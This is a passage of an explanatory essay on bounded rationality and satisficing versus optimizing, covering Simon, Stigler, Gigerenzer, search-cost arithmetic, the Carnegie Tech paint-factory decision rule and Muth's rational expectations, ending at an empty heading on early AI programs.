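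Their best argument is that a simple rule can beat a complicated one even when computing power is unlimited. Someone using a heuristic called "take the best" to judge which of two cities is larger checks the most reliable clue first, such as whether either is a national capital. They go through the clues in order until one favors a city, then choose that city and ignore the remaining clues. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999), in *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?*, compared this rule with multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues together, on 20 sets of real data. Regression was more accurate on the cases used to set up the two methods, with 77 percent correct against 75, but take the best was more accurate on new cases, with 71 percent against 68. A method that estimates many weights from a few cases also fits chance patterns in those cases. The three-point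 margin is small, though, and should shrink or disappear when there is enough data to estimate the weights well.

Kahneman and Tversky's reading of bounded rationality keeps the optimizer as the standard. Kahneman wrote in 2003 that they had tried to map bounded rationality by studying the biases that separate people's beliefs and choices from the optimal ones in rational-agent models. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* lists their program under theories in which people fail to meet the standard, and Simon and Gigerenzer under theories that change the standard. Kahneman and Tversky's program later influenced several writers on AI risk.

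Maximizing expected utility could be the standard for a good choice even if a heuristic were the best advice for making one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to arithmetic. Peano's axioms are the standard for correct arithmetic, but no teacher would use them to improve a child's sums.

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, described a difficulty with the theory. Suppose a woman has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from things she already knows, so to comply fully with the theory she would have to compute it. If the computing cost more than the prize, she would be worse off for trying to come as close to the ideal as she could, which is what defenders of ideal standards often say real people should do. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected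 that any attempt would lead to paradox.

Gigerenzer and Selten's approach avoids this problem by judging a rule by its results instead of its agreement with axioms. It still needs a measure of success, such as the percentage of correct answers. A researcher who looks for the rule with the highest score in a given environment is optimizing over rules, even if the people who use the rule are not. Simon's hungry animal only had to find its next meal in time, so Simon could call its rule good enough without comparing it with any other.

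## Whether satisficing is optimizing with search costs included

An economist can accept that people settle for the first good enough option and still deny that this conflicts with optimizing. Looking further takes time and money, so someone who stops early may have correctly judged that more searching wasn't worth it. This reply to Simon goes back to Stigler's *The Economics of Information* (1961), which uses the example of buying a second-hand car and treats knowledge of prices as something a buyer must spend time or money to get.

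The argument runs as follows:

1. Finding another option costs something.
2. A rational searcher continues while the expected gain from one more option is greater than its cost, and then stops.
3. In many problems, this amounts to setting a standard and taking the first option that meets it.
4. Taking the first option that meets a set standard is satisficing.
5. Satisficing is therefore optimizing with the cost of search counted.

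In Stigler's own model, the buyer decides in advance how many sellers to ask, which Lippman (2016), in *Search and the development of the economics of information*, calls "fixed sample search". A standard for acceptance appears when the searcher considers options one at a time. Simon had worked out such a case in the appendix to his 1955 article, where the owner of a house receives one offer a day from a known distribution and sets the acceptance price that maximizes her expected return. Artinger and colleagues regard this as the first model of search with known probabilities.

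### The best acceptance price

Suppose that offers for a house are equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, that each costs the owner $200 to obtain, and that an offer lapses if she refuses it. To find her best acceptance price, r, ask what she would gain by seeking one more offer when she could already have r. The next offer is higher than r with probability (20,000 − r)/10,000, and when it is higher, it is higher by (20,000 − r)/2 on average. Her expected gain is the product of the two:

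(20,000 − r)² / 20,000

She should continue if this is more than $200 and stop if it is less. The two are equal when 20,000 − r is 2,000, so her best acceptance price is $18,000. One offer in five is that high, so she needs five offers on average, which cost $1,000. The offer she accepts averages $19,000, which leaves her $18,000. If she accepted anything above $15,000 instead, she would need only two offers on average, which cost $400, and her average sale price of $17,500 would leave her $17,100.

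Satisficing is indeed the best way to search in this example, and also in some problems with no search costs. In the "secretary problem", an employer interviews candidates in random order, must accept or reject each one on the spot, and wants the very best. As Artinger and colleagues point out, the optimal strategy is to reject the first 37 percent and then hire the first candidate who is better than all of those.

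But the conclusion doesn't follow. Although an optimal searcher satisfices in these problems, a satisficer optimizes only if she has the right standard. The owner who accepts $15,000 is also satisficing, and she gives up $900 on average.

### Behaving "as if"

Few people who sell a house do this calculation. Milton Friedman had answered this kind of objection in 1953, arguing that economists should judge a theory by the accuracy of its predictions, not the realism of its assumptions. An expert billiard player makes his shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls, even if he has never studied physics. Likewise, the owner only has to behave as if she had calculated the best acceptance price.

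Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, his Nobel lecture, remarked that economists who take this line "believe that businessmen maximize, but they know that economic theorists satisfice." More substantially, he objected that the predictions economists usually checked did not distinguish between the two theories. People generally buy less of a good when its price rises, for example, but Gary Becker, who defended the classical theory, had shown in 1962 that they would do so under many decision rules, including irrational ones, because a price change alters what they can afford. Economists also did not have to rely on such indirect tests, since they could observe people making decisions. When researchers examined individual choices, such as whether to buy flood insurance, they found large departures from expected utility, so people were not even behaving as if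 they had done the calculation.

This evidence is harder to use against the search-cost argument, because an observer can rarely see the searcher's costs. An acceptance price of $15,000 would be optimal if each offer cost the owner $1,250 in money, time and worry. An economist who can choose the cost after seeing the behavior can make almost any acceptance price optimal, so saying the owner acts "as if she optimized" rules out very little. Caplin and Dean (2008) made the related point that researchers cannot infer how people searched from their final choices alone, since a simple model can fit any pattern of such choices.

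### What the seller has to know

Simon's main answer was that the calculation requires knowledge the searcher lacks. He wrote in 1955 that a seller needs virtually complete information about the probabilities of offers in all relevant later periods to set the best acceptance price. A seller without that information would start with a high price, watch the offers, and adjust the price gradually "without ever making probability calculations".

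Suppose the owner in the example is wrong about her market, and offers stop at $17,000. The table gives the average amount that each of three rules would leave her, both in the market she expects and in the actual one.

| | Offers reach $20,000 | Offers stop at $17,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to $18,000 | $18,000 | She never sells |
| Keep to $15,000 | $17,100 | $15,300 |
| Start at $18,000 and go down $500 after each refusal | About $17,700 | About $14,400 |

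The rule that was optimal for the market she expected is disastrous in the one she is in, where she pays $200 for each offer and refuses them all. The $15,000 rule does very well there, though partly by luck, because $15,000 is close to the best acceptance price in that market, about $15,330, which would earn her only $27 more. A satisficer who had kept to a fixed standard of $18,000 would have done as badly as the optimizer. The falling standard gives a tolerable result in both markets, though it is not the best of the three in either, and the owner doesn't need to know which market she is in.

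An economist could reply that a rational seller would also learn. If offers really reached $20,000, the chance of ten in a row below $17,000 would be under 3 percent, so she should become suspicious by the time she has spent $2,000. But to learn optimally, she would have to list the markets she might be in, give each a probability, and then revise the probabilities and work out a new acceptance price after every offer. In his Nobel lecture, Simon made the same complaint about economic theories of information in general. These theories treated the cost of information as a fact about the environment, like a price, and so gave the decision maker even more to compute.

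He also conceded that, in the long run, people who keep adjusting their aspiration levels might choose just as an optimal searcher would with search costs included. Several experiments that Artinger and colleagues review support this, since people who could learn from experience came close to an optimal stopping rule. Most people have little chance to learn this way when selling a house, however, because they sell only a few in their lives and the market may change between sales.

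### Deciding how long to deliberate

Working out an acceptance price takes time, which is also a cost, so the owner should do the calculation only if it would earn her more than her time costs. In the example it would earn her $900 more than the $15,000 rule, but she finds this out only by doing it. She could first estimate what the calculation is worth, but the estimate also takes time, so she would have to decide whether to make it, and so on without end. Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser analyzed this regress in "Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision" (1988).

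The regress is a problem for the claim that people have optimized with *every* cost counted, because at some level they must have stopped deliberating without working out that it was best to stop. They can still act, because they can stop deliberating without that calculation.

In 1991, the economist Barton Lipman gave mathematical conditions under which an endless hierarchy of decisions about how to decide is equivalent to one larger choice problem, which has an optimal solution. This helps a theorist who wants a consistent model of an agent with limited reasoning, but not the owner of the house, who would find the larger problem even harder than her original one.

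I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking, proposed a different standard. He called maximizing expected utility "Type I" rationality, and maximizing it after allowing for the time and effort of thinking "Type II" rationality. A Type II agent may use a crude rule when careful calculation would take too much time or effort, so satisficing could be rational in Good's sense. Type II rationality is a sensible aim, but the owner would still have to estimate how much time and effort more thought would take and what it would achieve. At some point she has to rely on a judgment she has not checked by calculation.

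Type II rationality also faces the problem Savage raised about betting on a remote digit of π. An agent deciding whether a calculation is worth doing must be uncertain of its result, and the standard theory doesn't allow that. In 1983, Good suggested treating the agent as uncertain about which digit an imaginary accomplice, who knows the answer, is keeping back. The agent can then give probabilities to the possible answers without contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this device as a trick that changes the subject of the uncertainty, and the device doesn't tell the agent when to stop thinking.

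Another approach is to stop the regress after one step. The searcher compares stopping now with stopping after one more piece of information, and ignores anything that might come later. If refused offers for the house stayed open, this comparison would give the exact answer, $18,000. But they lapse, so stopping after one more offer means taking whatever comes, which is worth $14,800 on average after the $200 search cost. The owner would therefore accept anything above $14,800, and that threshold is too low. The comparison is only a heuristic, but it can be useful in harder problems. Artinger and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Xavier Gabaix and others, in which people chose among eight options with nine attributes each and had to uncover the attributes one by one. The fully optimal search was too complex to compute, but a one-step rule could handle the problem, and the participants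 seemed to use it. People who search this way weigh costs against benefits, as Stigler supposed, but they have not worked out that one step is the right distance to look ahead.

Someone or something other than the agent can also do the optimizing. Evolution or long practice may leave an agent with a good rule that it never chose, and a designer can look for the best program that a given machine can run, a standard AI researchers call bounded optimality. The agent then follows its rule and faces no regress, but the designer still does, since looking for the best program also takes time and money.

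Simon could say that people also satisfice about deliberation and stop thinking once a plan seems good enough. One can still ask how they chose that standard. A satisficer can answer that it came from habit or past experience, but someone who claims to have optimized with all costs included has to say that it was the best standard available, which starts the regress.

### The best order of search

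In 1955 Simon had no theory of the order in which people examine their options. Twenty years later, in "Optimal Problem-Solving Search", he and the statistician Joseph Kadane worked out what the order ought to be for a searcher who will accept any solution and wants to minimize the cost of finding one. In one example, the searcher is hunting for buried treasure and knows each site's chance of containing a chest and the cost of digging there.

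The rule is to divide each site's probability of treasure by its cost and dig first where the result is highest. Suppose that site A has a 50 percent chance of treasure and costs $500 to dig, and site B has a 20 percent chance and costs $100. B offers two percentage points for every $10 and A offers one, so the searcher should dig at B first, even though it is less likely to hold treasure. If she starts with B, she expects to spend $100 plus an 80 percent chance of another $500, or $500. If she starts with A, she expects to spend $500 plus a 50 percent chance of another $100, or $550.

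Simon and Kadane also solved the harder case in which the searcher has to examine some places before she can reach others. Suppose a third site has a 60 percent chance of holding treasure and costs only $50 to dig, but she must first spend $100 to remove a layer of rock that contains nothing. Together, removing the rock and digging offer a 60 percent chance for $150, or four percentage points for every $10, so she should start there. This lowers her expected spending to $350.

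This result combines satisficing and optimizing. The searcher satisfices over treasure, since she doesn't try to find the largest chest, but she optimizes the order in which she digs. Simon's objection about knowledge still applies to his own theorem, because she needs to know the probabilities and costs. If she has only rough estimates, she can still use the ratio as a heuristic.

### How people search

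A researcher testing whether people satisfice has to observe the options they pass over before deciding. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, designed an experiment to do this. Students at New York University chose among 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money, each written in words as a string of either three or seven additions and subtractions. When 22 students could take as long as they liked, they missed the largest amount 38 percent of the time, and their choices fell short of it by an average of $3.12 a round. With 40 of the longer strings to choose from, they missed it 65 percent of the time.

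In the main experiment, 76 students could change their selection at any time during two minutes. The selection that counted was the one they had made as of a random moment, which they learned only afterward. This gave them a reason to always select the best amount they had found so far, so the researchers could follow their search. The records of 68 students fit a pattern of examining options one at a time and almost always switching to larger amounts. Caplin and colleagues then estimated the amount at which these students typically stopped looking.

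| Number of options | Short strings | Long strings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

A fixed standard at these levels correctly described about 86 percent of decisions to stop or continue with short strings and 78 percent with long ones, where chance would give 50 percent. Two other explanations did worse. Students who found a large amount early finished quickly, so they were not stopping after a fixed time. A model in which they looked at everything and made mistakes in arithmetic predicted that, with 40 long strings, they would miss the best option 44 percent of the time, but they missed it 81 percent of the time.

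The experiment also bears on whether the students were optimizing with search costs included. Nobody could observe how costly the students found the adding, so any single standard in the table would be optimal at some cost. Comparing the standards is more informative. An optimal searcher would lower the standard for long strings, which take more effort to add, and the students did. But an optimal searcher would use the same standard for 10 options as for 40, because the value of looking at one more does not depend on how many remain. The students' standard rose by more than half. In the two-minute version, an optimal searcher would also lower the standard as time ran out, since late improvements were less likely to count, but Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that the students did this. They suggested that people may bring a rule of thumb from ordinary life, where looking at more options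 also teaches them what is available. The students had less to learn than most people who search, because they had seen a graph of how the amounts were distributed.

Sellers in real markets know less. In *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025) tracked the online prices of two BMW models in Germany for 15 months, covering 16,356 cars from 628 dealers, and interviewed 55 dealers. A typical dealer started near the middle of the price range for matching cars, kept that price for about a month, and then cut it by about 3 percent. Cuts made up 97 percent of all price changes. The asking price works as an aspiration level that falls when no buyer meets it, much as Simon described.

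Artinger and Gigerenzer conclude that 97 percent of dealers used such a heuristic, but this includes 19 percent who never changed a price. The other 78 percent fit Simon's account of a falling standard better. Dealers also seemed to adapt to local conditions, keeping a price for about 3 percent less time for each additional competitor in the region. But local conditions and dealer characteristics together explained less than 8 percent of the variation in how long dealers kept a price.

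An optimizing dealer who was unsure of demand might also start high and cut the price of a car that did not sell, so this pattern alone doesn't decide between the theories. The pricing of matching cars is more telling. For 14 percent of cars, the same dealer was offering a matching car at a different price on the same day, usually because one had been on the lot longer. If a car fails to sell at €25,000, the matching car is probably overpriced too, and we would expect an optimizer to use that information. The dealers mostly changed prices on a schedule, and 88 percent of those interviewed said they reconsidered prices at fixed intervals. Artinger and Gigerenzer report first evidence that this can earn more than the pricing strategy in a standard equilibrium model, where sellers set prices at random within a range. They compare it with only one optimizing model there, and a modeled seller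 who learns about demand might earn more.

Researchers have found similar behavior elsewhere. In a 2020 study of taxi drivers, Artinger and colleagues compared two utility models with four satisficing rules. For the vast majority of drivers, the satisficing rules best predicted when they ended their shifts. Most stopped after working a fixed number of hours or earning a fixed amount. In 2012 Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe tracked shoppers' eye movements as they chose among familiar brands of instant noodles. A model in which shoppers had a separate minimum for each attribute predicted their choices much better than a utility model. But after finding an acceptable packet, the shoppers looked at more information to check it before choosing, whereas Simon's rule is to take the first satisfactory option.

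## Bounded rationality and rational expectations at Carnegie Tech

In 1948 William Larimer Mellon gave $5 million to found Carnegie Tech's business school, the Graduate School of Industrial Administration. Its first professors, including Simon, wanted to replace managers' rules of thumb with rules based on mathematics and statistics. Economists, engineers and organization scholars worked there in mixed teams, funded largely by the military. Klein counts seven Nobel laureates in economics whose research the school fostered.

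From the autumn of 1952, the Office of Naval Research paid for a project at Carnegie Tech on planning production. The project contributed to both Simon's theory of bounded rationality and its near opposite, *rational expectations*, the hypothesis that people's forecasts match, on average, the predictions of the correct economic model. John Muth, who proposed rational expectations in 1961, had worked on the project with Simon and co-wrote the resulting book.

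### Feedback control in a factory

Before the Navy project, the school had worked for the Air Force's Project SCOOP, and its researchers had split over how to plan. The economist William Cooper and the mathematician Abraham Charnes used linear programming to find the best blend of aviation gasoline. Simon and Charles Holt, an engineer turned economist, started from the *servomechanism*, a device that measures its own error and acts to correct it. A thermostat, for example, turns the furnace on when the house is too cold and off when it is warm enough.

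A factory can regulate its stock of finished goods the way a thermostat regulates temperature. A manager who wants to have 100 trucks in stock speeds up production when there are fewer and slows it down when there are more, without forecasting sales. Simon and Holt built a model of this kind for a truck assembly plant. They also recognized that feedback can be unstable. Suppose the stock falls to 80, and extra trucks take two weeks to build. The manager orders 20 more in the first week, still counts 80 in the second, and orders another 20. If sales are otherwise steady, he ends up with 120 trucks, cuts production, and may then let the stock fall too low.

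In a 1955 comment on planning in firms, Cooper and Simon used servomechanisms to distinguish "rational" from "adaptive" behavior. In their terms, economic man is rational because he always strives for the optimal position. An adaptive system adjusts to the future "whatever it may be", without first predicting it and attaching probabilities. The owner of the house was adaptive when she lowered her price after each refusal. The two can overlap, since an engineer can calculate how strongly a thermostat should respond to an error. The Navy project did something close to this.

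### The paint factory

Holt led the Navy project. He and his colleagues interviewed managers at 15 companies and chose to study a factory of the Pittsburgh Plate Glass Company, which they disguised in their memoranda as the "Viscous Manufacturing Company". The factory made about 500 types of paint and regularly stocked about 1,500 items, counting the different can sizes. Sales of most items varied widely with the seasons.

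Every month the manager had to set the rate of production and the size of the workforce before he knew how much he would sell. *A Linear Programming Approach to Production and Employment Scheduling* lists the costs to balance in such a problem: regular pay and overtime, hiring and layoffs, inventory and shortages. If the manager matched production to sales, he would constantly hire and lay off workers. If he kept production level, he would have to store paint for months before the busy season.

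Simon and his colleagues, among them Holt and Franco Modigliani, assumed quadratic costs for this factory. Roughly, each cost rises with the square of the distance from its best level, so a stock that is ten barrels too large costs four times as much as one that is five barrels too large. With quadratic costs, a *linear decision rule* gives the cheapest plan, so the manager only has to multiply a few numbers by constants and add them up.

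A small example shows why. Let L be last month's production, S expected sales, and P the production the manager has to choose. Suppose that changing the level of production costs 2(P − L)² and that missing expected sales costs (P − S)². The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which means that 4(P − L) + 2(P − S) = 0, or:

P = (2L + S) / 3

If the factory made 100 barrels last month and expects to sell 130, it should make 110, closing only a third of the gap because abrupt changes are expensive. The paint factory's rules had the same form but more terms, covering its inventory, its workforce and its expected sales over several months. They responded to errors much as a servomechanism does, with constants calculated by minimizing a cost.

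Holt, Modigliani and Simon presented the rules in *A Linear Decision Rule for Production and Employment Scheduling* (1955). Setting up the rules took three man-hours with a desk calculator, and using them took five minutes a month. The team estimated that the rules would have lowered the factory's costs by 8.5 percent a year over six years. The rules also worked with rough data. Someone who put the costs at twice or half their true level would have paid only 11 percent more than someone with the right figures.

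This is a large saving for five minutes of arithmetic, but it was hypothetical. The team had compared the company's record with how the rules would have performed, as Holt, Modigliani and Muth stated in *Derivation of a Linear Decision Rule for Production and Employment* (1956). More than twenty years later, *An Appraisal of the Empirical Performance of the Linear Decision Rule* called the rule an "implementation failure" and found no report of a company using it. The *Appraisal* re-examined the paint company's figures and proposed an explanation, which was that once a company manages its inventory better, it may gain little by also coordinating inventory with production and employment.

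The rules needed forecasts of sales, and the team found a cheap way to make them. Robert Brown, a consultant at Arthur D. Little, recommended adjusting each forecast by a fraction of its last error:

new forecast = old forecast + w × (actual sales − old forecast)

If w is 0.2, and a factory that expected to sell 100 barrels sells 150, its next forecast is 110. The forecast is a weighted average of all past sales, with weights of 0.2 for the latest month, 0.16 for the month before, 0.128 for the month before that, and so on, but the clerk only has to keep the previous forecast. Holt visited Brown in early 1957 and extended the formula to trends and seasons. According to Klein, this version became one of the most widely used forecasting methods in business, far more successful than the decision rule it had served.

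### When the average forecast is enough

A forecast of 110 barrels says nothing about whether sales might be 90 or 200. The team could ignore this because of a result that Simon called *certainty equivalence* and proved in a 1956 paper. In its simplest form, it concerns someone who chooses a quantity x before knowing demand, D, and whose cost is the square of the difference. Let m be the average forecast of demand and e the forecast error, so that D = m + e and e is zero on average. Then:

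(x − D)² = (x − m)² − 2(x − m)e + e²

Now take the average over all possible errors. The middle term disappears because e averages zero. The last term becomes the variance of demand, a measure of how spread out it is, which the choice of x cannot change. The expected cost is therefore:

(x − m)² + variance

This is lowest when x = m, so the best choice is the same as if demand were certain to be m.

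Suppose that demand is equally likely to be 80 or 120 barrels. The factory should make 100, at an expected cost of 400. If demand is equally likely to be 40 or 160, the expected cost rises to 3,600, but the factory should still make 100. The best output stays the same because the cost is the square of the gap between output and demand. If the factory instead lost $3 for every barrel it was short and $1 for every barrel left over, it should make 120 barrels in the first case and 160 in the second, although expected demand is 100 in both.

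Simon proved that if costs are quadratic, a manager planning over many periods can treat average forecasts as certain, carry out the first month's decision, and recalculate a month later with new forecasts. The manager does not need to know the probabilities of different levels of sales. Simon later admitted that a quadratic curve cannot represent a factory for which shortages are worse than surpluses.

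In his Nobel lecture, Simon used the paint factory to explain a choice that anyone with an unmanageable problem has to make. They can find the optimum for a simplified world, as the team did, or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. A planner taking the second approach might include all the complications of batches and delivery dates, and try out schedules until one kept shortages and overtime within set limits. Simon thought neither approach was better in general. The optimum for the simplified world may be a poor plan for the real factory, and a planner who stops at a satisfactory schedule may miss a much better one.

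Klein argues that the team's limited data and computing capacity led Simon to bounded rationality. In 1954 Simon and Holt did tell the Navy that a theory of rational decisions is about "how to decide, given certain kinds of information and certain computing capacities". But Simon had worked out his model of satisficing shortly before the Navy contract began, and in his Nobel lecture he traced the underlying problem to his 1934–35 study of playground management in Milwaukee.

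The city's school board and its public works department ran the playgrounds together and often disagreed about how to divide the money between maintenance and supervised play. Simon's economics books suggested that they should shift money from one to the other until an extra dollar did as much good in one as in the other. He concluded that they couldn't, because nobody could measure what an extra dollar achieved. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a gray city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place for children to play together with adult guidance. The paint factory gave Simon a precise example of a problem he had known about for almost twenty years.

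### Muth's reversal

Muth trained as an industrial engineer before coming to Carnegie, where he became an instructor in 1955. People had adopted the smoothing formula as a rule of thumb because it took little computation and was fairly accurate. In a 1960 paper, Muth worked out the conditions under which it would be optimal. It gives the best possible forecast when some shocks change the level of sales permanently and others last for a single period.

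Muth made a much broader claim in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (Muth 1961). Simon had argued that economists' assumption of rationality could not explain many observed phenomena, especially changes over time. Muth cited him and took the opposite view, that "dynamic economic models do not assume enough rationality". In such models, a firm maximized its profit but forecast prices by a crude formula. Muth proposed that firms' expectations are, on average, the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. He meant this to describe firms, not to advise them. Individual firms could disagree and make mistakes, and their managers did not have to solve equations.

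*Rational Expectations* (Hoover and Young 2011) records a panel discussion of Muth's paper fifty years after its publication. The economist Robert Lucas, who had taught at Carnegie with Muth, called Simon "the god" of the business school and was still struck that someone as junior and shy as Muth had challenged him.

Muth explained his idea with a market for a product that takes one period to produce and that nobody can store. Suppose the product is pigs and the period is a year. Let p be the price and pᵉ the price that farmers expect when they decide how many pigs to raise, with everything measured as a difference from its normal level:

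Demand: quantity bought = −βp

Supply: quantity produced = γpᵉ + u

The numbers β and γ measure how strongly buyers and farmers respond to the price, and u stands for accidents such as disease. Farmers sell everything they produce, so the two quantities are equal, and the price is:

p = −(γ/β)pᵉ − u/β

Suppose that γ/β is 0.8 and an outbreak of disease raises the price to 10 above normal. In the older "cobweb" theory, farmers expect last year's price to continue, so they raise too many pigs, and the price falls to 8 below normal. They then raise too few, and the price rises to 6.4 above normal. The swings slowly die out, though they would grow if γ/β were more than 1.

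Under rational expectations, farmers expect the price that the model predicts. Accidents average zero and nobody can foresee them, so the predicted price is −0.8pᵉ. Setting pᵉ = −0.8pᵉ gives pᵉ = 0, which means that farmers expect the normal price. If they all expected a price 5 above normal, they would raise so many pigs that the price would average 4 below normal. The oscillation therefore vanishes, and the price returns to normal as soon as the outbreak is over.

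The table compares these two cases with a third, in which farmers use the paint factory's smoothing formula.

| How farmers forecast | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's price | 10 | −8 | 6.4 | −5.1 |
| Smoothing formula, w = 0.5 | 10 | −4 | −0.4 | −0.04 |
| Rational expectations | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The farmers who use the formula get close to the rational result by the third year, although they know nothing about supply and demand. They are partly lucky, because a w of 0.5 suits this market. With a w of 0.9, the price would still be 4.5 above normal in the third year.

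Muth needed Simon's certainty equivalence theorem to set up this model, and he cited Simon's 1956 proof. The farmers in the model respond only to the average price they expect, not to how uncertain it is. The theorem implies this if their profits are quadratic.

Muth thought the only real test of his hypothesis was whether it explained the facts better than its rivals. The cobweb theory implies that farmers expect high prices when prices are about to be low, so forecasts and outcomes should move in opposite directions. In several studies they moved in the same direction, but the forecasts changed less than the prices. Rational forecasts would behave this way, because they leave out whatever nobody can foresee. The cobweb theory also implies that price peaks come less than three production periods apart on average, but the observed gaps tended to be longer. Muth warned that this comparison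 was unreliable, because the shocks themselves might last for several periods.

This was good evidence against the idea that farmers repeat the same mistake forever, but much weaker evidence that they forecast as well as possible. In the rival theories Muth considered, farmers always used a fixed formula. A theory in which they try another formula when the first keeps failing would have been closer to Simon's view, but Muth's rival theories didn't include one.

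### Pricing in a department store

Two other members of the school, Richard Cyert and James March, developed Simon's ideas into a theory of business in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a firm as a coalition of people who want different things and who set targets for measures such as sales, profit and inventory. When the firm misses a target, its managers look for a solution, usually close to the problem. When it meets its targets easily, it builds up "organizational slack", such as extra staff or higher pay than necessary, which it can cut in bad times.

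Cyert and March tested this approach by predicting prices in one department of a large store. They learned the department's pricing rules and wrote them as a computer program. For ordinary goods, the rule was to divide the cost by 0.6 and move to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost the store $9 would sell for $14.95. The program predicted the price to the cent in 188 of 197 ordinary cases (95 percent), 56 of 58 sales (97 percent) and 140 of 159 markdowns (88 percent).

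An economist using a theory of profit maximization would have needed to measure the demand for each item to do as well. But Cyert and March tested the rules in the same department where they had learned them, so the test shows that they described its routine accurately, not that other stores behaved the same way. It also doesn't explain why the store divided by 0.6. An economist could answer that competition had driven out stores with worse markups.

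*Historical Roots of the A Behavioral Theory of the Firm Model* cites 1964 reviews of the book in the *American Economic Review*, *Econometrica* and the *Economic Journal*, so economists did not simply overlook it. Simon thought that organizational slack made such theories unattractive to many economists. A firm with slack can survive far from its optimum, so its response to a change in the market depends on its own procedures. An economist has to study those procedures to predict the response.

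### From one market to the whole economy

Muth's paper received little attention at first. Hoover and Young searched the journal archive JSTOR for "rational expectations" and found 38 items from the 1960s, 509 from the 1970s and 3,150 from the 1980s. Much of this growth began with Lucas, who taught at Carnegie from 1963 to 1974. In 1971 he and his colleague Edward Prescott applied the idea to investment in a competitive industry. Each firm's investment depends on the prices it expects, and those prices depend on the investment of all the firms, so they solved for both at once. Lucas, Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace then extended the approach to money, inflation and unemployment.

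Their most disputed conclusion was that monetary policy could affect employment only by surprise. Suppose a central bank always expands the money supply by 5 percent when unemployment rises. If firms and workers know this, they expect prices to rise by 5 percent and set their own prices and wages to match, so the policy causes inflation without creating any jobs. Besides rational expectations, this result requires prices and wages to adjust quickly and the public to know as much as the bank does. Klein finds it ironic that methods from military planning ended up in an argument against government attempts to steer the economy.

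Lucas said that when he was a student at Chicago, hostility to planning was so strong that nobody taught him to ask how people should use their information to form expectations. At Carnegie, he said, he learned from Muth and others that asking how people should decide is a powerful way to explain what they do. He and his colleagues took the kind of mathematics used to give the Navy advice for managers and used it to describe how people in general make decisions.

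### Why economists followed Muth

Economists had good reasons to prefer Muth's approach, and the best one concerns changes in policy. Suppose the government announces it will start buying pigs next year, which will raise the price. Farmers who rely on last year's price, or on a smoothing formula, won't respond until the price has gone up. Real farmers would probably start raising more pigs at once. Muth pointed out that economists often need to predict how expectations will change when the market or the available information changes, and they can't do this with a formula that fits past behavior. The same problem affects Cyert and March's program, which might fail if the store's market changed enough for the department to drop its rules. Still, the argument requires only that people respond sensibly to news, not that their forecasts match the correct model.

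Rational expectations also made economic models consistent. Wallace observed at the 2011 panel that economists had always assumed something similar in models without time, where nobody believes the price is 10 when it is 5. Muth extended this to future prices. An economist who rejects rational expectations has to explain why people in the model keep making the same mistake without ever noticing.

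Muth also argued that if economists could forecast much better than firms, they could profit by speculating, running a firm or selling their forecasts. This is most convincing for financial markets, where a few well-informed traders can move prices. In Econlib's entry on rational expectations, Sargent gives stock prices as one of the earliest and most striking applications. Investors look for patterns in past prices and remove them by trading on them, so the remaining changes are unpredictable after adjusting for dividends and discounting. The argument is weaker for a household or a small factory. Stephen DeCanio objected in *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience* (1979) that competition will drive out poor forecasters only if good forecasting is not too costly or difficult. He found the literature "strangely vague" about how people could come to have rational expectations.

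Finally, Muth offered a single hypothesis that economists could apply to any market and then modify. He showed, for instance, how to represent a market in which some firms get their information later than others. Simon and his allies had many hypotheses, which Simon described in his Nobel lecture as an "embarrassing richness of alternatives" that did not yet form a coherent whole. He also admitted that nobody knew how to use the many case studies of business decisions as a formal test. An economist who gave up rational expectations had to choose among dozens of rules, and the choice could change the results. This made rational expectations convenient, but it is not evidence that they are true.

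### Simon's objections and his move to psychology

Simon saw a "historical irony" in this. In his view, the paint factory's quadratic costs had been a simplification that made an intractable problem manageable, and Muth had turned them into a defense of perfect rationality. Simon objected that acting on such expectations maximizes profit only if costs really are quadratic, so he suggested calling them "consistent" instead of "rational". This is a fair criticism of Muth's market model, but not of his whole hypothesis, which he also stated for the full range of possible outcomes and their probabilities. A firm that knew these could maximize its profit with costs of any shape, although the calculation would be much harder.

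Simon's objection about learning is more serious. In the pig market, only one price comes true when farmers expect it, but this does not explain how they would find it. They don't know β and γ, and while they are learning, their mistakes change the prices they are trying to learn about. Simon noted in 1978 that Albert Ando and Benjamin Friedman had shown that rational expectations could have quite different implications for policy when conditions keep changing and people are still learning. He thought it was too early for a final judgment, which he expected to rest on evidence.

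Some economists later tried to fill this gap. In *Bounded Rationality in Macroeconomics* (1993), Sargent studied people who learn about the economy as a statistician would, and linked this work to Simon's. Sent's *Simplifying Herbert Simon* (2005) counts the attempt among the misrepresentations of Simon, because it used his criticism of mainstream economics to strengthen the mainstream. Klein reports that Muth, by contrast, came closer to bounded rationality in later work and questioned the quadratic approximations he had once relied on.

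By then the business school had divided too. Simon had helped design its first curriculum and had served as acting dean, but he recalled in his autobiography that he was often in the minority as orthodox economists gained ground. His own interests had also shifted. In 1952 he had begun working with Allen Newell and a group of psychologists at RAND who were simulating an Air Force information center, and he came to think of decisions as a way of processing information. He said in a 1999 interview that his main work in economics after 1960 was "to philosophize" about it. His research was now in psychology, where he and Newell wrote computer programs as theories of how people solve problems.

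## Early AI programs as heuristic problem solvers

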